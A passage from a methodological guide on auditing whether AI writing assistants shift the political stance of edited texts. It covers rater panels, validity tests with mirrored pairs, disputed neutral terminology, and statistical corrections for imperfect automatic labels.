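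Expert adjudication suits questions with a defensible answer, such as whether a sentence is a quotation or whether a slogan has a known meaning, but it makes the result depend on one person's judgment. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), two annotators labeled the stance of 200 documents, and the one with more experience in political science settled their disagreements. With only two annotators, the final labels under this rule are the ones the more experienced annotator would have produced alone. The other annotator's work helps only to measure how reliable those labels are. An independent expert who sees both annotators' reasons, but not which version is the edit, would be a better adjudicator.

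Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves the difference between a text that everyone reads the same way and one that divides readers. This approach needs more raters, and its percentages describe only the people who took part. Suppose 80% of left-leaning readers and 40% of right-leaning readers think a text supports a policy. A panel with 70% left-leaning readers would report 68% support, while a balanced panel would report 60%. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* discusses weighting labels to match the target population and modeling subgroups separately. Auditors can do both if they ask raters about their politics.

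A model with rater effects estimates each text's label distribution and each rater's habits together. Luo and colleagues used one that accounted for which labels raters favored and how strongly. Agreement among their raters (alpha) ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds, and most disagreements were between adjacent labels. Some passages, including "The global warming debate is over," received all three labels. A stance classifier trained on the estimated distributions did better in validation than one trained on only the most probable label.

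Such models help when different raters label different texts, because texts labeled by a strict rater would otherwise seem to have drifted more. They are riskier if they give less weight to anyone who often disagrees with the rest. If only two of eight raters know that "come and take it" expresses support for gun ownership, a model could treat the two best-informed raters as the least reliable.

The best method depends on whether the audit is about the text's author or its readers. Van der Velden and colleagues suggest fixed definitions and thorough training for studies that draw conclusions about a text's author, but not for studies of how audiences interpret it. An audit of editing can therefore use majority votes or adjudication by trained raters to measure the stance of the wording, but it needs the full distribution of ordinary readers' judgments to measure perceived stance.

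### When the majority stays the same

Suppose an assistant changes "I still think we should do it" in the minimum-wage example to "there is still a case for doing it." Suppose also that 90% of readers say the writer of the original supports the raise and 10% say the writer is neutral, but after the edit, 55% say supportive and 45% say neutral. The majority label is "for" both times, so a transition matrix built from majority labels would count the stance as preserved.

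This can reasonably be counted as drift. At least 35 of every 100 readers would describe the writer's position differently, and if the writer had 10,000 readers, 3,500 fewer would recognize the writer's support. The majority label is also less stable than it seems. If the auditor asked only three readers about each version, the majority labels for the original and the edit would differ about 43% of the time.

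One argument against counting every change in the distribution of annotators' labels as drift is that an edit may make the stance less clear without replacing it. In that case, most annotators still identify the writer's position correctly. Counting every change would also penalize edits that only make a confusing draft clearer.

It seems best to count the change from a 90/10 to a 55/45 split among annotators as drift in perceived stance, but not as a flip. The writer's own statement of their position helps show whether the edit misled readers or helped them. The auditor should also report the majority label, to show whether the most common reading changed.

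This standard requires enough readers to measure the change. With ten readers per version, about as many as Röttger and colleagues had for each paragraph, the 95% margin of error on the 35-point difference would be roughly ±36 points. With 50 per version, it would be about ±16 points. An auditor who can't afford 50 readers for every edit can start with a small panel and use a larger one only for edits on which the small panel disagrees.

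## Whether the measures are valid for contested politics

A larger panel makes a measurement more precise, but it may still measure the wrong thing. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and it is valid for a claim if its scores support that claim. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is therefore perfectly reliable. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers had Llama models label immigration statements ten times, the labels were almost identical from run to run (Krippendorff's alpha near 1), but agreement with human coders was only 0.56 for the better of the two models.

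The same scores can be valid for one claim and not for another. In tests by Kotte, a small model called Zephyr labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as human labelers did. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the totals matched only because these errors happened to cancel. Its labels were therefore poor evidence about any single tweet. With the same error rates, it would label 28% of tweets as hateful in a collection where only 10% were.

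Claims that an assistant favors a party also need extra evidence, because a pull toward gun control shows only a bias on that issue. To test for partisan bias, *IssueBench* (2025) had to add data on where American voters stood on 20 issues. It found that models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on all but three.

### Four tests of validity

| Test | Concrete check | Warning sign |
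|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Change one part of the stance at a time, such as the verdict, its strength or a reservation | No instrument in the audit responds to one of the changes |
| Agreement between instruments | Score the same edits with two different kinds of instrument, and correlate the signed shifts within each side | The scores agree but the shifts don't |
| Response to known changes | Write five versions of a text, from firm support to firm opposition, and have readers confirm the order | The scores come out in another order, or move when only the style changes |
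| Equal accuracy across sides | Make the same alterations to both texts in each mirrored pair | The instrument misses or invents more drift on one side |

A writer may care about more than the polarity and intensity of a stance. *Rethinking stance detection* points to research on attitudes, which also studies how certain people are, how much an issue matters to them and whether they see it as a moral obligation. An edit that changes "I still think we should do it" to "decency requires us to do it" turns a policy preference into a duty, but a score from 0 to 1 might not change. Auditors don't have to measure every component, but they can't claim to have checked one that none of their instruments detect.

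**Agreement between instruments.** For *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot for three rounds and scored the stance of all 1,209 messages in three ways. A GPT-5.5 judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 and 0.65 with two embedding measures, which correlated at 0.73 with each other. The 0.73 correlation may partly reflect errors that the embedding measures share because they are similar. An editing audit measures something closer to the change in stance from a person's first message to their last. The judge's scores for this change modestly tracked changes in people's survey answers, but the embedding scores did not.

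Two instruments can easily agree on scores but disagree on shifts, because texts differ from one another far more than an edited text differs from its original. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.30 for true stances, 0.05 for true shifts, and 0.10 for the independent error each instrument adds to every score. The instruments' scores will correlate at 0.90, but their shifts at only 0.11. Pooling supporters' and opponents' texts can hide this disagreement. If an assistant moderates every text, any two instruments that can distinguish the sides will agree that supporters' texts moved down and opponents' texts moved up, even if they disagree about every individual text.

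**Response to known changes.** Telling a model to change a text's politics doesn't guarantee the intended change. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), seven models wrote articles from assigned ideological perspectives, and the majority label from human annotators matched the assigned perspective only 75% of the time. Human readers therefore need to confirm the change in each altered text before researchers use it to test a measure.

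Stance scores should also stay the same when an edit doesn't change the stance. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, sorted debate posts by reading difficulty, which they calculated from sentence and word length. Several models tended to label difficult posts about marijuana as opposed to it and easy ones as supportive. For posts about Barack Obama, three of the five models associated difficulty with support, while for posts about abortion, difficulty had little effect. An assistant that lengthens sentences could therefore appear to shift a text's stance, in a direction that depends on the topic. But the models were small or are now old, and the researchers compared different posts, which may have differed in more than difficulty. Testing the same post rewritten at two reading levels would better isolate the effect of difficulty.

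### Equal accuracy across political sides

An instrument that makes more mistakes on one side can make an even-handed assistant look slanted. Suppose an assistant flips the stance of 5% of texts on each side, and the instrument detects 90% of those flips. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the remaining supporting texts and 12% of the remaining opposing ones as flipped, the measured flip rates will be 6.4% and 15.9%. The assistant will seem to flip opposing texts about two and a half times as often as supporting ones.

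Dubreuil and colleagues measured a related gap with a statistic called equal opportunity, which compares how often a model recognizes the same true label in two groups. An audit can adapt it:

false-drift gap = P(drift reported | stance kept, supporting text) − P(drift reported | stance kept, opposing text)

A second gap, for drift that the instrument misses, uses texts whose stance did change. Mirrored pairs make both gaps measurable:

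1. Start with well-matched pairs on several topics.
2. Edit both texts in each pair by hand in the same three ways: change only the style, soften the verdict by one step, and reverse the verdict.
3. Have new readers from both sides confirm what each edit did.
4. Run the instrument, and compare its false and missed drift by side.

This takes many pairs, because even with 200 pairs and a false-drift rate near 5%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about ±4 points. That is precise enough to detect the bias of the instrument in the example, but not to rule out a small bias.

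Published accuracy figures seldom show whether a classifier is equally accurate on both sides of an issue. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that precision, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct, ranged from 85% for environmental protection to 69% for law and order. These figures don't compare sides of the same issue, but because precision varies by issue, an audit that tests each party's favorite topics could still measure one party's texts less accurately.

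Older experiments show how training data can produce unequal errors. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then trained each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation. The four copies had nearly the same overall accuracy on one hate speech test (88.3% to 88.8%). But the left-trained copies were better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-trained copies tended to be better at detecting hatred of white people and men, though many of these differences were only one or two points. On misinformation, each side's models were less sensitive to false claims from media on their own side.

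These results are out of date for current models, and the tasks were not stance detection. But they show that models with similar overall accuracy can make errors that affect different groups.

Newer evidence is more reassuring. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models' partisanship scores for 250 news segments with human scores. Grok-4.1-fast, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did about equally well (R² of 0.82 to 0.84), even though earlier studies had reported differences in their political bias. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the level of disagreement among people about a text predicted a model's agreement with them better than their demographics did. A model's political reputation is therefore a poor reason to reject it as a judge. Neither study tested whether models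 detect the same small edit equally well on both sides, so an audit still needs the mirrored pairs.

### Why political text is hard to score

Political communities develop phrases that reveal a writer's side to readers who recognize them. *Polarization and Morality* (2024) ranks phrases from Reddit discussions of abortion. "Forced birth" stands out in the pro-choice community and "life begins at conception" in the pro-life one. An assistant that changes "forced birth" to "abortion bans" may preserve the writer's policy position but remove the phrase that showed which side they were on.

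Phrases are an unreliable guide to stance, though, because people also repeat their opponents' words. "Bodily autonomy" ranks third among two-word phrases in both communities. An instrument that treats it as a pro-choice signal would misread a pro-life writer who quotes the argument to reject it. Irony causes a similar error. A test set needs enough texts that use coded language, quote opponents or are ironic to report accuracy on each type separately, because an instrument could have high average accuracy by reading only plain statements correctly.

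Some stance targets cover several policies. To measure support for COVID-19 lockdowns, Joseph and colleagues combined survey questions about staying home, closing businesses, canceling large events and limiting restaurants to takeout. Someone who strongly approved of two measures and strongly disapproved of the other two would count as neutral. Annotators also struggled with this target. For 61% of the lockdown tweets, neither annotator was very confident, and agreement on those tweets was only 0.40 (alpha). If an edit turns "close the bars but keep the schools open" into "support sensible restrictions", only separate targets for bars and schools will show that the edit removed the writer's position on each.

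Other positions fit neither "for" nor "against". A writer who says "Scrap the minimum wage and pay every low earner a subsidy" opposes a higher minimum wage but wants low earners to have more money. Shortening this to "We shouldn't raise the minimum wage" keeps the polarity but deletes the subsidy proposal. Raters can catch such losses if the form has a space for any alternative the writer supports.

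### Text labels and writers' own survey answers

Joseph and colleagues labeled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people who had also answered surveys about Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns or vaccines. Leaving aside neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in a survey, as had about 25% of those whose tweets seemed anti-Trump. But when a tweet seemed pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown, the person's survey answer matched over 90% of the time.

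In the surveys, 44% of respondents were neutral about vaccines and 18% about masks, but annotators recognized almost none of these people as neutral from their tweets. People may tweet mainly once they have made up their minds. The whole gap can't be due to people changing their minds between survey and tweet, because two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, regardless of the time between them.

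The 30% figure would probably be lower in an ordinary sample. The researchers drew similar numbers of people from each survey group where they could, so anti-mask respondents were overrepresented. Suppose the two sides were equal in number and annotators correctly labeled 95% of pro-mask respondents. For 30% of "pro-mask" labels to be wrong, annotators must have given that label to about 41% of anti-mask respondents. At the same rates, only about 9% of "pro-mask" labels would be wrong in the full survey, where 66% of respondents were pro-mask and 15% were anti-mask.

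For an audit, the direction of the annotators' errors matters more than their number. The errors consistently made writers look more liberal than their survey answers did. If researchers took the original stance from a survey and the edited stance from annotators, some conservative writers would appear to change stance even if the assistant returned their posts unchanged. Annotators need to label the originals too, so that the same error affects both versions.

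Later comparisons only partly answer the question. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) reports that the share of pro-mask Twitter users in each state correlated at 0.63 with a survey on mask wearing. That supports comparisons between states, but the correlation would be just as high if the labels overstated support by 20 points everywhere. The comparison also doesn't link any tweet to its writer's own answer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues made that link for emotion instead of stance by asking 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts. Outside readers' majority labels agreed with the writers' labels at a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

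### When the neutral word is itself in dispute

Suppose a writer drafts "As a pro-life voter, I want the state to stop funding this clinic", and an assistant applies a house style that replaces "pro-life" with "anti-abortion". An editor who supports abortion rights may see the new term as neutral, because it names the policy and removes a slogan implying that the other side is against life. The writer may see it as partisan, because it describes them by what they want to ban rather than what they want to protect. If the assistant changed "pro-choice" to "pro-abortion", supporters of abortion rights would probably call the edit partisan and opponents would probably call it neutral.

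Neither side's preferred name is a safe default in the abortion debate. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), a study of euphemisms, lists both "pro-life" and "pro-choice" among 71 terms that its annotators found only in euphemistic use. Replacing both names equally often doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because a house style that changes them to "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights" leaves one side with "anti" and the other with "rights".

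*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, so neither does political bias, understood as a departure from neutrality. An editing audit can avoid part of this problem because it compares the edited text with the writer's original, not with a neutral text. For example, it could show that an assistant replaced "pro-life" in 80% of posts and "pro-choice" in 10% without deciding which words are neutral. A style guide's recommendation is not enough to show that the replacement is harmless.

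The substitution in the example doesn't change the stance toward clinic funding, so it isn't a flip. Readers from both sides can rate the two versions to show whether it changes how strong the writer's views seem. Mirrored pairs can reveal other uneven word choices. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) identifies one that is easy to count, which is hedging one side's inconvenient facts heavily while stating the convenient ones flatly. An assistant treats the sides differently if it adds "some claim" to the forecast that a higher minimum wage will cost jobs but not to the forecast that it will help families, even if the overall stance of each text is unchanged.

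The baseline for neutral language can also vary with the subject. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) used stance detection on the official booklets sent to Swiss voters and concluded that they favored two of four issues. The researchers noted that a stance is easier to express with words such as "pesticides" than with "tax rate", so they set a separate neutral baseline for each context. An audit that uses one baseline for every topic could score emotional vocabulary as a stronger opinion.

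### Whose reading should count

The main argument for using readers from the writer's community is that they know its language. They recognize coded phrases and jokes, and can tell whether a new name for their movement is an insult. They are also the people whose trust the writer may lose if an assistant misrepresents the writer.

Some evidence suggests that readers better understand writers who are similar to them, but the advantage is small. In the emotion study by Li and colleagues, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had an average F-score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these. LLMs scored 0.40, so a reader doesn't have to belong to the writer's group to have the relevant background knowledge. Sharing a political community might help more with stance than sharing demographics helps with emotion, but that would need to be tested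 separately.

The case for a general audience is that employers, neighbors and opponents also read posts, and an edit that insiders understand may still mislead other readers. Insiders may also fill in a deleted demand from memory, as annotators may do when they see a party's name.

A general audience also misses some slant, because people stop noticing slanted terms that everyone uses. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites "minister of defense", which news reports use even for governments waging wars of aggression. Readers who find that title neutral can't point out the judgment built into it.

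Ratings from the writer's community should therefore count for more in claims about fidelity to the writer, and ratings from a sample of the platform's audience should count for more in claims about public debate. Both are worth collecting for political text, because the two groups may react differently to the same edit. If pro-life readers see a 12-point shift after an assistant changes "pro-life" to "anti-abortion" and other readers see none, an average of 6 doesn't match either group's reaction.

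### Three findings from 2026 that seem to conflict

Three studies from 2026 reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile, but they differed in nearly every part of their design.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues | Tsirtsis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | More neutral essays | More extreme-seeming writers | A pull toward one side on many topics |
| Task | People write an essay, using a chatbot as they like | A model writes a paragraph, which the writer can edit | A model improves a post or turns an argument into one |
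| Input | Whatever the user types, which can be just the question | A rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph | A tweet or a single sentence |
| Instrument | An LLM's label of for, against or neutral | Readers' ratings on a 0–100 scale | Classifiers without a neutral label |
| Population | 100 native English speakers in the US | 1,501 British adults | Existing tweets and web sentences |
| Topics | Whether money leads to happiness | 100 political propositions | 13 contested topics |
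| Comparison | Heavy users and other people without AI | Each writer's AI-assisted and own paragraphs | Each edit and its original |

A single assistant could produce all three results, so they don't contradict one another. Suppose it moves two opponents of a policy from 35 and 40 to 50, and two supporters from 65 and 70 to 90 and 95. Half the texts are now neutral, compared with none before. The average distance from neutral has risen from 15 to about 21 points, so the writers seem more extreme overall. The average signed shift is about 19 points toward support. Researchers who each reported only one of these numbers would describe the same assistant differently.

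That shows only that the findings can be compatible. The most likely reason one study found more neutrality and another more extremity is that the models received different input. The essay study was the only one in which the model could receive a question without the writer's position. That study's heavy users were also self-selected.

The measurement tools could also explain some of the difference. The LLM that labeled the essays may have overused "neutral", as the smaller models Kotte tested did, but this would distort the comparison only if it happened more often with heavy users' essays. The classifiers in the study of posts had no neutral label, so they could not have found an increase in neutral texts.

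"Money leads to happiness" has no obvious partisan side, so a political pull would also be hard to see there. Tweets that clearly take a side are already closer to the extreme than hesitant paragraphs are, which leaves an edit less room to push them further. Sampling only correctly classified tweets probably removed many of the hesitant ones.

The cheapest useful comparison would be to swap measures between the studies. Readers could rate the happiness essays and the edited tweets on the 0–100 scale, and an LLM with a neutral option could label the British paragraphs and the tweets. If readers also placed many of the heavy users' essays near 50, the LLM's labeling would no longer plausibly explain the neutral essays.

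Separating the remaining explanations would require a broader version of the experiment suggested for the happiness essays. Researchers would use a balanced set of topics and randomly assign the model to receive only the question, the writer's rating, a list of reasons or the full draft. They would score every result, including flips and rejected edits, with all three instruments. If neutral texts increased only when the model received the bare question, the input would explain the conflict. If the LLM rated the same edits as neutral that readers rated as extreme, the instruments would explain it. If the shift toward one side appeared on the same topics whatever the input, and readers from both sides confirmed it, it would be a property of the assistant.

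## Combining the instruments in a large audit

An audit of thousands of edits needs several instruments, because each one fast enough to run on every edit misses some kinds of drift, and people can read only a fraction of the texts.

| Instrument | Detects best | Main blind spot | Relative cost | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Added, dropped or contradicted claims | Changes of emphasis | Low, but rises with length | Locating the claims that changed |
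| Embedding similarity | Changes of subject, large cuts and additions | Reversals made with a few words | Lowest | Finding edits that abandon the original |
| Stance classifier | Shifts toward or away from a named target | Strength of opinion | Low once trained | Estimating the average shift on fixed topics |
| LLM judge | Polarity on any target, lost reservations | Moderate versus strong opinions | Moderate | Labeling each version, then listing what changed |
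| Writers | Departures from the intended stance | Changes they accept without noticing | High | Claims about fidelity to the user |
| Readers | Changes in the perceived stance | Details missing from the one version they see | Highest | Claims about public debate, and checking automatic labels |

Automatic instruments can score every edit, and people can then measure how often those scores are wrong. The auditor must decide in advance which human judgment the scores should match. In the examples below, an edit is a flip if the majority label from a panel of readers changes to the opposite stance.

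### Why people should also check unflagged edits

A staged audit could run as follows:

1. Score every original and edit automatically, and flag possible flips by a fixed rule, such as "the classifier or the LLM judge reports a flip".
2. Group the edits by the side the original took and by whether the rule flagged them.
3. Draw a random sample from every group, taking a larger share of the flagged edits, and record each edit's chance of selection.
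4. Have people label the sampled texts without telling them which ones the rule flagged.
5. Weight each labeled edit by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose an audit covers 2,000 edits of posts that oppose a policy, and the rule flags 280 of them (14%). People check half of the flagged edits (140) and a tenth of the others (172 of 1,720). They confirm 66 flips in the first group and find 2 in the second. Each flip found in the first group represents two flips, and each in the second represents ten, so the estimated total is 132 + 20 = 152 flips, or 7.6%. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±1.9 points. That margin is rough because people found only two flips among the unflagged edits, and the true rate could be above that range.

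If people had checked only the flagged edits, they would have learned that about 47% of the flags were right, but not how many flips the rule missed, because those are all among the unflagged edits. The flagged edits contain about 132 flips, which could be 85% of a total of 155 or half of a total of 264.

A very small sample of unflagged edits isn't much better. If people checked only 17 of the 1,720, each would represent about 101 edits, and a single flip would raise the estimated rate by five percentage points.

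Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a safety model. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero, and items with no score get a typical score. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, and an LLM then labels them. An audit of edits could use the size of a flagged shift in place of the risk score. It could also weight edits by audience size, if the aim is to estimate how often readers see stance shifts rather than how often the assistant makes them.

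### Correcting the flip rate

Sometimes people can't label the audited edits, perhaps because the posts are private or because the audit runs every week. If the auditor knows the rule's error rates from other texts, a formula can correct the raw rate. Suppose the rule catches 85% of true flips and falsely flags 8% of texts whose stance the edit preserved. If r is the true flip rate, the flagged share should be

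0.14 = 0.85r + 0.08(1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.85 − 0.08) ≈ 0.078

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, gives a corrected rate of 7.8%, or about 156 flips. The rule would catch 132 of them and add about 148 false flips, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges.

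Suppose the audit also covers 2,000 edits of posts that favor the policy. The rule flags 5% of them, and its false-flag rate for these posts is 4%. If it again catches 85% of true flips, the corrected flip rate is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.85 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. True flips are so rare in this group that about four in five flags are false.

An auditor might be tempted to combine the two sides and use the average false-flag rate, 6%, for both. This changes the results considerably:

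| Method | Against | In favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | 14.0% | 5.0% | 9.0 points |
| Separate false-flag rates (8% and 4%) | 7.8% | 1.2% | 6.6 points |
| One pooled false-flag rate (6%) | 10.1% | −1.3% | 11.4 points |

The pooled correction widens the gap seen in the raw data and produces a negative flip rate, which is impossible. Software that replaces negative rates with zero would hide this sign that something is wrong.

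Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case in real data. Judges were much worse at grading one model's answers to biology questions than another's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear less accurate, with high apparent confidence.

Fiedler recommends checking the denominator of the correction, which is the share of true flips caught minus the false-flag rate. In the invented audit, it is 0.77 on one side and 0.81 on the other. Any error in the numerator is divided by this number, so a two-point error in the false-flag rate has a modest effect here but would shift the result by about ten points if the denominator were 0.2. Fiedler also recommends estimating the denominator separately for each group, with a confidence interval for the difference, and warns that pooling may be unsafe even if the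 interval contains zero. For example, with 150 preserved texts per side in this audit, the false-flag rates would differ by 4 points, with a margin of ±5.4. An auditor could call that difference insignificant, pool the rates, and report a gap 1.7 times too large.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the 8% comes from 150 preserved texts and the 85% from 50 true flips. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

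variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/m<sub>0</sub> + r²s(1 − s)/m<sub>1</sub>] / (s − f)²

Here p is the share of n edits that were flagged, f is the share of m<sub>0</sub> preserved texts that were falsely flagged, and s is the share of m<sub>1</sub> true flips that were caught. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For posts against the policy, it is about ±5.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

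Scoring more edits automatically would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would be ±5.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-flag rate. Checking 600 preserved texts instead of 150 would reduce the margin to ±3.4 points, while checking 200 true flips instead of 50 would leave it at ±5.6. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to decide how to divide the human labels. In this audit, the best ratio would be about nine preserved texts for every true flip.

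This uncertainty also widens the margin on the comparison between sides. The raw gap is 9.0 points, with a margin of ±1.8. If the auditor has the same numbers of checked texts for each side, the corrected gap is 6.6 points, with a margin of ±6.9. The audit would still suggest that the assistant flips opponents' posts more often, but it would no longer rule out equal treatment.

The correction is therefore a poor substitute for labeling the audited edits directly. If people labeled 200 randomly chosen edits and ignored the automatic scores, the margin would be about ±3.7 points. Correcting with borrowed error rates makes more sense when many audits can use the same checked texts.

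The correction also requires the error rates to carry over to the audited texts. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if flips are more common in the checked texts than in the audited ones, as long as the instrument's error rates on flips and on preserved texts stay the same. An auditor can therefore deliberately include extra flips in the checked texts, but these may be easier to detect than real ones, particularly if they were made by inserting "not". If the rule catches only 60% of the assistant's real flips instead of 85%, the true rate is 11.5%. If instead the false-flag rate is 8% on human copyedits but 12% on AI rewrites, the true rate is only 2.7%.

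Using flips that people found by checking flagged edits would be worse still, since the rule has by definition caught all of those. Pinterest avoids such problems by drawing its validation texts from the same kind of sample as the texts it measures. An auditor who can do that can also use the methods below, which don't need error rates from other texts.

### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

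Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine automatic scores for many texts with human labels for a few. Their method starts with the automatic average and subtracts the average error that people find:

estimated rate = average automatic score − average of (automatic score − human label)

The first average covers the large set of edits, and the second covers the labeled ones. The method makes no assumption about the instrument's accuracy, but its basic form requires that the labeled edits be a random sample from the same population and that the instrument has not learned from them.

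Suppose people label 200 more randomly chosen edits of posts against the policy. The rule flags 30 of these (15%), and people find 17 flips (8.5%), so the rule overestimates the flip rate by 6.5 points. Subtracting this error from the 14% flagged in the main set gives an estimated flip rate of 7.5%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the automatic scores / N)

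where n is the number of labeled edits and N is the number in the large set. When N is much larger than n, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, so a few human labels limit the precision however many edits the instrument scores.

The method narrows the margin only if the instrument is accurate enough. At the error rates in this audit, the margin would be ±4.2 points, wider than the ±3.7 from the 200 human labels alone. The rule raises so many false flags that its errors vary more than the human labels do.

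*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that fixes this by giving the automatic scores an adjustable weight, λ:

estimated rate = human average + λ × (automatic average in the large set − automatic average in the labeled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, λ = 0.4 gives 8.5 + 0.4 × (14 − 15) = 8.1%, with a margin of about ±3.1 points, a modest improvement on human labels alone.

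Design-based supervised learning handles unequal chances of selection, so it suits the staged sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, first train a model on the labeled texts to predict the human label from the automatic scores and other information. They do this in rounds, so that the model never learns from the text whose label it is predicting. They then calculate an adjusted outcome for every text:

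adjusted outcome = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

For an unlabeled edit, the adjusted outcome is just the prediction. Suppose an unflagged edit has a predicted flip probability of 0.01 and a one-in-ten chance of being selected for labeling. If people label it as a flip, its adjusted outcome is 0.01 + 0.99/0.1 = 9.91. If they label it as preserved, the outcome is −0.09. These values aren't meaningful for a single edit, but their average estimates the true flip rate even if the predictions are poor. An auditor can also use them in a regression to compare topics, sides or assistants.

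Egami and colleagues' method requires only that the human labels are accurate and that every text's chance of being selected for human labeling is known and above zero. They tested it on 18 datasets. In one on misinformation, where the LLM's labels were 77.6% accurate, 95% confidence intervals based on those labels alone contained the true rate only 0.6% of the time. Adding 100 human labels with their method raised this to 96.2%. The typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the LLM was right only 56.6% of the time, the method's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone.

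In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared using a model's full set of label probabilities with using only its top label, testing GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three datasets. After human correction, the probabilities gave more precise estimates in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The typical error fell by 3–21% with prediction-powered correction and by 1–4% with the design-based method. An audit should therefore store probabilities where it can instead of reducing them to "flip" or "no flip".

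In their results on hate speech, prediction-powered correction with λ fixed at 1, which gives the scores full weight, was less precise than human labels alone for two of the three models, even with the probabilities. The design-based method with probabilities was more precise than human labels alone every time, which makes it the better default. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends such corrections and provides tutorials for software packages for both methods.

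### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

Correction is necessary even when labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even 95% accurate labels can bias a result if the errors are related to the variable researchers are studying. In an audit of political slant, that variable is the side a post takes.

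In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 LLMs repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels and the human labels disagreed about whether a difference was statistically significant or which direction it went. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Conclusions chosen at random would have been wrong 62.5% of the time.

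Most errors were missed differences rather than invented ones, and errors were most common near the significance threshold, where a small change in the data can change the result. The models tested are now old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so current models may have lower error rates. Still, high accuracy on a task didn't guarantee correct conclusions, and prompt wording accounted for under 1% of the explained variation.

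Correcting the estimate greatly reduced false positives, but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and LLM labels. With 100 human labels and no LLM, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures. An auditor who plans to accuse a company of political bias should care most about avoiding false positives, so a corrected estimate or human labels alone would be the right basis for that claim. A regulator looking for early signs of bias might accept more false positives, then collect more human labels before acting.

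Uncorrected labels are sometimes closer to the truth than corrected ones. On reports of protests, Wang and Li found that all three current models had smaller typical errors without correction. When an instrument has little bias, correcting it mainly adds noise from the human sample. But an auditor can't know that the bias is small without human labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, make the same point about economic research, and add that the choice of model or prompt can change estimates greatly without such a check.

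### Repeated texts and many comparisons

The margins of error above hold only if the 2,000 edits are independent. If they are five edits each of 400 posts, with a correlation of 0.5 between edits of the same post, they are equivalent to about 667 independent edits, and the margin for posts against the policy rises from ±5.7 to ±6.3 points. If the checked texts also come in groups of five related edits, the margin rises to nearly ±10 points.

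A simple remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. The auditor redraws whole posts, with all their edits, and redraws the checked texts separately. Fiedler recommends matching the redrawn unit to the design in this way. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues used.

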